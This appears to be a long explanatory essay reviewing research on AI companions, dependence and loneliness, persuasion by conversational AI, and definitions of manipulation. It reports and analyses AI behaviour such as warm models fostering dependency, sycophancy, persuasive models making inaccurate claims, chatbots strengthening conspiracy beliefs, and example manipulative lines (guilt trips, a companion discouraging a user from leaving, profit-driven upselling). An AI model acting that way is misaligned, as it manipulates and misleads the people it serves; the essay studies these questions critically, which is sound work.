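In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one of these five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they got, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and answered a survey a month later.

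The researchers were testing an idea from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave a cigarette he will barely enjoy. If a chatbot had a similar effect, people would become sadder to leave it while enjoying it less.

After the first session, people rated the warm models about 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about four points, because people had tired of the warm models and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. They also felt less and less understood.

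| Rating out of 100 | Difference between the warm and cold models |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI more as a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Most of these ratings peaked at the milder of the two warm settings, and the warmest version put some people off. This isn't very reassuring, because commercial models were already close to that peak. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their test model with a quarter of the vector added.

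On the last day, participants learned that the researchers were about to shut the servers down. They could leave or stay for a farewell conversation without extra pay. Of these participants, 44% stayed, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Some must have stayed out of politeness, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. But those who stayed in the main trial had also reported much more sadness about their conversations ending. The coldest model also got a surprising number of farewells, perhaps from people curious about how it would respond, so the farewell rates of the warm and cold models didn't differ significantly overall.

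Warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones just after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or on social health (loneliness and connectedness). People who spent the month on personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than the single-session group, whereas the policy group had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent better. This is plausible, though it again relies on comparing two studies with different participants.

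### One extra person in twenty

Averages can hide individual differences, so the researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. Both rose for 44.8% of participants and fell for 19.1%, while 12.7% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.4% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming.

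Relationship-seeking models made this last pattern more common, with an odds ratio of 1.32. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 1.32 and an overall rate of 23.4% imply rates of roughly 21% with the cold models and 26% with the warm ones:

- With the cold models, the odds are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
- With the warm models, they are 1.32 × 0.266 = 0.351.
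- Odds of 0.351 correspond to a probability of 0.351 / 1.351 = 0.26.

The pattern appeared in 26% of people who got a warm model and 21% of those who got a cold one. That difference of five percentage points means one extra case for every 20 people who get a warm model instead of a cold one. The pattern was about 24% more likely with a warm model, not 32%. When the researchers compared personal conversations with a warm model to policy debates with a cold one, they found one extra case for every 12 people.

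These figures warrant some caution. The analysis was exploratory, and the classification counts any rise or fall, however slight, so someone who became a little sadder and a little more bored counts as showing signs of dependency. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and 93% had enjoyed the study, so some may just have been sorry that it was ending. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so flattery could explain part of the apparent effect of warmth.

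The trial's main limitation is that the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot every weekday. It therefore couldn't show whether anyone would choose to use the chatbot too much, which is mostly what dependence means. The best evidence on this is that a month with a warm model led people to say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no such effect. Lonelier participants found the models less engaging than others did but expected to seek more AI companionship afterwards, which is the most worrying result in the study if they act on that expectation.

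### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Warmth had no effect on loneliness in that trial, but everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so it could not test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. In the short run, it seems to be. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts. Another group talked to a chatbot that they believed was a person. Of the 601 participants, 305 failed a comprehension check, but including them gave similar results. According to De Freitas's summary, the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than YouTube or doing nothing. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the effect.

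In another experiment, people used a companion chatbot every day for a week. Each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for a more lasting effect, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

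Sam did improve students' mood. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students showed much less empathy in return. The researchers suspect that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after somebody, which Sam couldn't really offer them. Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of those paired with another student swapped contact details. The pairs had also met briefly in person beforehand, which gave them an advantage over Sam.

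Most of these students weren't very lonely, and they lived among thousands of people their own age. UBC quotes the study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, as saying that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Owen could be one of them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares chatbots to crisps, which a starving person should eat but which shouldn't replace proper meals. In another of her experiments, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it with the person concerned.

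In a longer trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect but would probably have detected a large average one.

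Within the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for company also saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano consider this a possible cause for concern. But their scale measured only the size of the impact, not its direction, so a great improvement in someone's friendships got the same score as great harm to them. They also did not randomly assign anyone to see Replika as human, so the link between seeing it as human and reporting a greater impact may arise because people who take a chatbot seriously are more inclined to say that it changed their lives.

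### Text against voice

A voice might create a stronger bond than text. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tested this with 981 people over four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and collected more than 300,000 messages.

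Fang, Liu and colleagues have published two different accounts of the same experiment. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reported that people who used voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of either voice or the type of conversation. Since the experiment was the same, the change must come from the analysis. The trial is therefore no longer evidence that voice protects people or puts them at risk. It also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone used one.

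People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Although the trial randomly assigned who got a chatbot with a voice, participants chose how long to talk, so this result does not show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

Heavy chatbot use could make people lonely, loneliness could lead people to use chatbots more, or something else could cause both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users have recently lost a partner or a job. Half of these 200 become heavy users, and 60% are lonely, whether or not they use the chatbot heavily. Of the other 800, 10% are heavy users and 20% are lonely, again regardless of use. Overall, about 42% of heavy users would be lonely, compared with about 25% of other users, even though neither heavy use nor loneliness caused the other.

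| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Recent loss | 100, of whom 60 are lonely | 100, of whom 60 are lonely |
| No recent loss | 80, of whom 16 are lonely | 720, of whom 144 are lonely |
| All | 180, of whom 76 (42%) are lonely | 820, of whom 204 (25%) are lonely |

In this example, the chatbot does not affect anybody's loneliness, yet heavy users are far more likely to be lonely. A researcher who knew about the losses could account for them, but nobody can measure everything that might matter. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that how much people used the chatbots did not directly predict loneliness. The factors that mattered included neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use.

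Following people over time shows which change came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). At each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later, so isolation and chatbot use seem to increase each other.

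However, the finding that chatbot use predicts later loneliness depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They found it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn suggest that a feeling may change more easily than someone's whole social life. They call the analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. They also asked about breakups, house moves and other major events, but these questions could miss a slowly failing marriage, which may lead someone to use a chatbot and leave them isolated months later.

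Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, examined how the harm might happen. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that chatbot use replaces time with people, but the estimated effect on wellbeing through this route is tiny. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Because the researchers measured all three things in the same survey, the results would also look much the same if people who became depressed stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot.

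The best test would take people who already use companions heavily and randomly assign half of them to cut down for a few months. None of these studies did this. The trials gave chatbots mostly to people who hadn't asked for one, and the surveys followed people who had chosen their own level of use. Together, they make it unlikely that a few weeks of moderate use does much for or against the average person's wellbeing. They can't rule out serious harm to a few. If one participant in 200 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had become worse by two standard deviations, which is a great deal, the average would have moved by only 0.01. (The duties owed to people in crisis depend on such cases, not on averages.)

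### When the company changes or withdraws a companion

The evidence about loss is clearer than the evidence about loneliness. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app with little warning. Many users found that the chatbot they had treated as a partner for months or years now rejected their advances, and some said its whole personality had gone. Luka restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February. Users also protested in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

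De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts before and after Replika's change and the arrival of GPT-5. Both changes led to angrier and sadder posts, but Replika users wrote more about sadness, poor mental health and the total loss of a companion. In both groups, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among people who had written about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. People who post on Reddit are probably more upset than most. But *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which active users also expected to mourn their Replika more than any other technology. According to later work by the same group, only the loss of a pet would be worse. Expected disappointment was no higher than for other products, so this seems to be grief rather than a customer's annoyance.

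Nguyen and colleagues recount that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate shut down permanently in 2023.

Users' grief at losing a model doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong. People also grieve when a favourite café closes, but the owner is still entitled to retire. A duty to keep every model running for as long as someone loves it would be impossible to meet and could be dangerous. OpenAI was right to withdraw the sycophantic update of April 2025 quickly, whatever its admirers thought. If a model makes people ill, their attachment to it is a reason to change it carefully, not to leave it as it is.

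Still, a companion company has more responsibility than a café owner, because it invited people to form the bond, charged them for it, and is the only one that can supply the character. It is more like a retiring doctor, who may stop work but has to warn patients, pass on their records and help them find somebody else. How much a company owes should therefore depend on what it encouraged and what it knew. Luka sold Replika as a companion, so it owed its users a good deal from the start. OpenAI sold ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, so it was more excusable that users' attachment surprised it in August 2025. After the protests it knew about that attachment, and two weeks was short notice for those users.

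How quickly a company can make the change also depends on the reason for it. It can fix a dangerous fault overnight and explain afterwards, but if it only wants to save money on servers, it can wait a few months. The company should tell people before they subscribe that the character may change, since they may decide not to get as attached to it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) says that no platform has yet designed a deliberate ending for such relationships. It argues that companies should give users closure and help them apply what they have learned to their relationships with other people. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, its recommendations include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of old conversations. Notice and copies are easy to provide and hard to object to, but a staged farewell is riskier. In the trial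 by Kirk and colleagues, around two thirds of people who said goodbye to a warm model felt more positive towards it afterwards. The farewell may have been a good way to end a four-week study, but this result isn't evidence that it helped anyone let go.

Suppose Robin's makers plan to replace its model in the spring. They could write to Owen two months ahead, tell him what will change and whether it is permanent, and let him download his conversations. They could refund the rest of his subscription if he doesn't like the new version, and give him the number of someone to ring if he takes it badly. The letter should come from the company, not from Robin, because if Robin told him that it was frightened of being switched off, he would be grieving over a fear that almost certainly didn't exist.

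## Persuasion in dialogue compared with a one-way message

When Nadia told Sunny that she hated owing money, it could answer that objection. A leaflet could have answered it only if the writer had anticipated it. This is the main reason to expect AI to be more persuasive in conversation than in a one-way message. But people who argue back may talk themselves further into their own view, and a chat may take several turns to cover what a leaflet could cover in a paragraph.

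Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or chooses through communication, whether or not the means are ethical. Its effect is the difference in average attitude between people randomly assigned to receive it and people randomly assigned not to. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to talk to a chatbot that argues for cheaper rail fares, and another 1,000 are not. Everyone then rates their support from 0 to 100. If the averages are 59 and 50, the effect is nine points. The second group is necessary because people often give a slightly different answer when they hear a question twice. The nine-point average could come from everyone moving nine points, or from one person in five moving 45 and the rest not moving.

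### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this effect for 19 language models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Their three experiments included 42,357 different people, all adults in the UK. The study's figure of 76,977 participants counts people again if they joined more than one experiment.

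Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue and explained their view. They then talked to a model with hidden instructions to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. They could leave after two turns without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants read a 200-word message the model had written instead of talking to it, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

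| Model | Effect of the message | Extra effect of conversation | Total for conversation | Extra as a share of the message's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points | about 9.0 points | 48% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points | about 10.5 points | 52% |

The points and the percentages describe the same gap. With GPT-4.5, the one-way message moved people by 6.9 points out of 100, and the conversation moved them by 3.60 points more, for a total of about 10.5. Conversation was therefore 52% more persuasive, which doesn't mean that it won over half its audience. For GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues give 41%, but the gap of 2.94 points is 48% of the message's 6.1-point effect, so their figure is either a slip or uses a different baseline.

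The researchers questioned participants in the GPT-4o experiment again a month later. Conversation had kept 36% of its immediate effect in one part of the experiment and 42% in another, which they describe as durable change. The supplementary tables show that the one-way message had kept about half of its effect. The conversation's effect was now 3.2 points and the message's was 3.0, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared, although the follow-up was too imprecise to rule out a remaining gap of a point or more. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their results "conclusively demonstrate" the greater immediate impact of conversation, but that claim does not cover its impact a month later.

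### What made some models more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive, but a model's later training mattered more than its size. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size.

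The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. With it, the smaller of the two was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big AI companies therefore won't stop everyone who wants a persuasive chatbot.

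The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

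Information about the user in advance made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and others also learned from or received details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The result eases the fear that companies will use personal data to find the one argument each voter can't resist. Tailoring may still matter, because a chatbot with no file on someone can respond to whatever they say. Nadia, for example, told Sunny herself that she disliked debt.

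### Persuasion and accuracy

Factual claims help persuade people, but the most persuasive models got more of them wrong. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores closely matched the model's. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

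The share of accurate claims was lower for the models and instructions that persuaded best. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

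The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. The average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about seven per conversation.

The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model told to produce 25 facts runs out of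 reliable ones.

If so, the trade-off can be avoided. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five percentage points without making them noticeably more or less persuasive. A company that wants to persuade honestly may have to make fewer claims per conversation, but it doesn't seem to need false claims to persuade people.

### Experiments that found no advantage

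Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared the two formats more directly and found no clear difference. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- It wrote a single message with a strong general argument.
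- It wrote a single message tailored to the participant's characteristics and opinions.
- It argued with the participant over six turns.
- It conducted a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

The first three conditions moved attitudes by similar amounts, typically between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of every message and conversation in a sentence. The summaries were much alike in all four conditions, which suggests that the conditions differed in format but not in substance.

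*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared three ways of moving Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether to reduce immigration. 287 people talked to GPT-4o, and 283 talked to another participant who would earn a dollar for persuading them. The remaining 277 read a list of arguments that GPT-4o and the human persuaders also had.

Walter found no significant difference between the three groups. People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it dealt best with their own concerns, but it didn't shift their views further. If anything, the text did slightly better. The experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who started in the middle. Some of the movement could have been random, since someone who starts at the end of a scale can only move inwards. Walter's earlier experiment on aid to Ukraine guarded against this by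 including a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot brought people about 0.4 points closer to the middle than the neutral one did, and part of that effect remained a month later.

The third comparison, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), was conducted in Hebrew and asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram or read a paragraph about each. Their discussion partner or the paragraphs' author was either a person or a GPT-4 bot. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. They changed 23.6% after talking to a person and 21.2% after reading paragraphs written by a person.

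This experiment is much less informative than the other two. It had only 50 people in each group, so the gap of 0.8 percentage points between the bot's two formats has a margin of error of about seven points. It also had no untreated group. The bot's opinions were random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. The percentages count any change of answer, including changes away from the bot's opinion.

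### Why the results differ

| Comparison | One-way text | Result for conversation | Result for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200-word message | about 10.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o after a month | 200-word message | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One general message | No clear advantage | Similar to six turns of argument |
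| Walter | List of arguments | No significant advantage | Slightly larger movement |
| Havin and Kleinman, bot only | A paragraph on each question | 19.2% of answers changed | 18.4% of answers changed |

The amount of information is probably part of the explanation. A nine-minute conversation can include more than 200 words of argument, so the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues varies the amount of material as well as the format. In Argyle's experiments, the main arguments were similar across formats. In Walter's, readers got the full list of arguments, while the typical AI conversation used only four of them. Conversation had an advantage when it could add material, but not when the text already contained the main points.

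However, information may not account for the whole gap. The average conversation in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues contained 5.6 checkable claims. At 0.3 points per claim, these would explain about 1.7 points of the roughly three-point gap, even if the 200-word message had contained none. This calculation is rough, since the models in the comparison may have made more claims than average. The rest of the gap could have other causes, such as answers to people's own objections or more time spent thinking about the subject.

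Walter's data also suggest that more facts don't always help. People who felt they had learned something moved further towards the middle, but in the AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with less movement. Walter suggests that the AI kept arguing after it had run out of new information. The cause could also run the other way, with the AI making more arguments when people didn't change their views.

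Some of the disagreement may be statistical. If conversation is 50% more persuasive than text, and text moves people by three points, as in Argyle's experiments, conversation would add only 1.5 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage of that size. Their results count against a large benefit from conversation, but not against the same percentage advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

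The subject may matter as well. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, so a chatbot has little to add. When the subjects were hundreds of British policy questions, many participants had probably never thought about the one they got, and a chatbot could tell them something new in every reply.

A fairer test would give one group a conversation and another group the same claims in a text of the same length, perhaps a transcript of someone else's conversation. None of these four studies did this. The most reasonable conclusion for now is that conversation is more persuasive in the short run than a brief message, mainly because it can contain more. The evidence that back-and-forth is persuasive in itself is much weaker.

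### Newer models and campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with what campaigns already use. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants. In the first, from August 2025, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges, and others discussed the proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. (These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with points on a 100-point scale.)

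All four models were more persuasive than the video, with Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. An earlier study by the same group, using an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models may be more persuasive. But as in a comparison with a short message, the difference in length could explain some of the effect. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, whereas a speaker would say about 150 in a one-minute video.

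Chen and colleagues also tested, word for word, the instruction to use information that had been most effective in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In their first experiment, it made no difference overall, but it cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Across both experiments, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and OpenAI's models less persuasive. The instruction therefore does not work for every model, and anyone who wants to know how persuasive a particular model is will have to test it.

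### Conspiracy theories and elections

Persuasive chatbots can also help people see that they are wrong. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief hardly changed among people who talked to the chatbot about something else. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

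Conversation is particularly suitable for countering conspiracy theories because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. Someone who thinks the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may be convinced by how a building fell or by who bought shares the week before, and a pamphlet would have to cover both. But the experiment had no group that read a pamphlet, so it doesn't show that conversation was necessary.

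Conversational AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the standard version did almost as well. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

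This result seems to conflict with the finding that political chatbots gained nothing from false claims, but the subjects are different. Both sides of an argument about rail fares have plenty of true facts, while someone arguing that the moon landings were fake has very few. Requiring a chatbot to be accurate therefore restricts it most when its conclusion is false, which is a good reason for the requirement.

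Elections fall in between, because voters can learn true things about candidates but there is no correct vote. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether a chatbot could change voters' preferences. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters about ten points towards a candidate they had opposed.

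The chatbots mostly talked politely about policy and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the persuasiveness found in this study and in the one by Hackenburg and colleagues "a good thing". This view has some merit, since it is better for voters to respond to evidence than to insults or slogans. But in all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side. Voters who respond to evidence can be misled when it is inaccurate, and most participants had no easy way to check it during the conversation.

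### Outside the laboratory

All of these studies paid their participants to pay attention, which campaigns don't do with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long and demanding conversation about politics. Suppose a campaign contacts 10,000 voters. If 2,000 people read a message that moves each of them by six points, the average effect across everyone contacted is 1.2 points. If only 100 people talk to a chatbot that moves each of them by nine points, the average effect is 0.09 points, even though the chatbot is 50% more persuasive per person.

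People may also change their stated views without changing how they act. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, very few participants copied a message to their member of Congress when given the chance, and the chatbot had no significant effect on how many did. In the immigration experiment, neither conversation nor text had a significant effect on how much money people gave to someone with the opposite view. Argyle and colleagues found that people who moved towards their opponents' position usually didn't come to see those opponents as more reasonable. Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions and support for candidates, not votes.

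Participants also heard from only one side. During a real campaign, someone who talks to one party's chatbot may see the other party's advertisement an hour later or argue with a colleague at lunch. If both parties use chatbots, some of their effects will cancel out.

These are reasons to expect smaller effects from campaign chatbots, but they apply less to the assistants that people already use. People start conversations with ChatGPT themselves. Many ask it about news, money and health, and they may come back every day for years. The experiments mostly tested one short conversation with a model instructed to persuade. They can't show what would happen if an assistant's ordinary answers leaned slightly towards one party or product and its users had no reason to think it was trying to persuade them.

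## Manipulation in conversation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives everyday examples, including guilt trips, nagging, emotional blackmail and making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. By contrast, a pharmacist who explains why a tablet works better with food is persuading people fairly.

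Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. A mugger's victim, for example, may think clearly but has no real choice. Deception is a common way to manipulate someone, but a guilt trip can consist entirely of true statements. Cohen (2018) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that some manipulation even causes false beliefs without being deceptive.

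Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common, and their definitions give different verdicts on cases like these:

- Owen tells Robin that he is off to bed. Robin replies, "You're leaving already?" and he stays another twenty minutes.
- A customer with a small, uncarpeted flat asks a shop's chatbot to choose between vacuum cleaners at €150 and €400. It says that people who really care about their home choose the dearer one, and she buys it.
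- Owen keeps skipping his blood-pressure tablets. A health assistant writes, "Imagine your sister finding you after a stroke." He feels guilty and takes them.

### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who find out afterwards feel played. The definition fits a chatbot's vacuum cleaner recommendation well if the shop told the chatbot to push the models with the highest profit and the customer took the recommendation for advice.

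The view that manipulation must be hidden fits the tablets example badly, because Owen can see that the assistant is trying to make him feel guilty. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind, but the assistant hid nothing and got its result, so its attempt doesn't seem to have failed. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice it, which shifts the burden from the company to its victims.

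The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Guilt about going to bed doesn't suit Owen's situation, because he isn't abandoning anyone. Some guilt about the tablets may be appropriate, since his sister would suffer. Nagging is a problem for this definition because it can work without giving anyone a faulty belief or emotion. To address this, Noggle widened the idea in 2025 to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's better judgement. Owen makes that mistake if he stays up knowing that he needs sleep.

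Both definitions require someone who is trying to manipulate. It may be impossible to find such a person behind Robin's question, because a model can produce it without any employee having written or wanted it. Klenk describes a similar case without a language model, in which software tries several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may contain a trick that the page's owner never chose.

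Klenk therefore defines manipulation by indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The "aim" can be a function, as when a recommendation system displays whatever holds attention, so the definition doesn't require a human who intends to manipulate. Robin's question is manipulative under this definition if it is there because it keeps people talking. The chatbot's remark is manipulative even if the more expensive cleaner is better, since the remark gave the customer no reason to think so.

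This definition may cover too much. People dress up for job interviews because it works, not because a suit reveals how well they do the job, and few would call that manipulation. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. One suggestion is to compare what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. For the vacuum cleaner, that might be "The cheaper one is enough for bare floors." A large difference between the two replies is a fairly good warning sign.

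*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms by a statement's effects, regardless of the speaker's aims. It compares a person's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, after seeing all the relevant information available to humanity and having enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the person's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

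Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the more expensive cleaner is worth the extra money, and would put it at 40% after reading every test and thinking it over. The chatbot's praise raises her estimate to 80%. She was 10 points from her considered view and is now 40 points away, so the praise was deceptive. If it had raised her estimate to 45%, she would have been only 5 points away.

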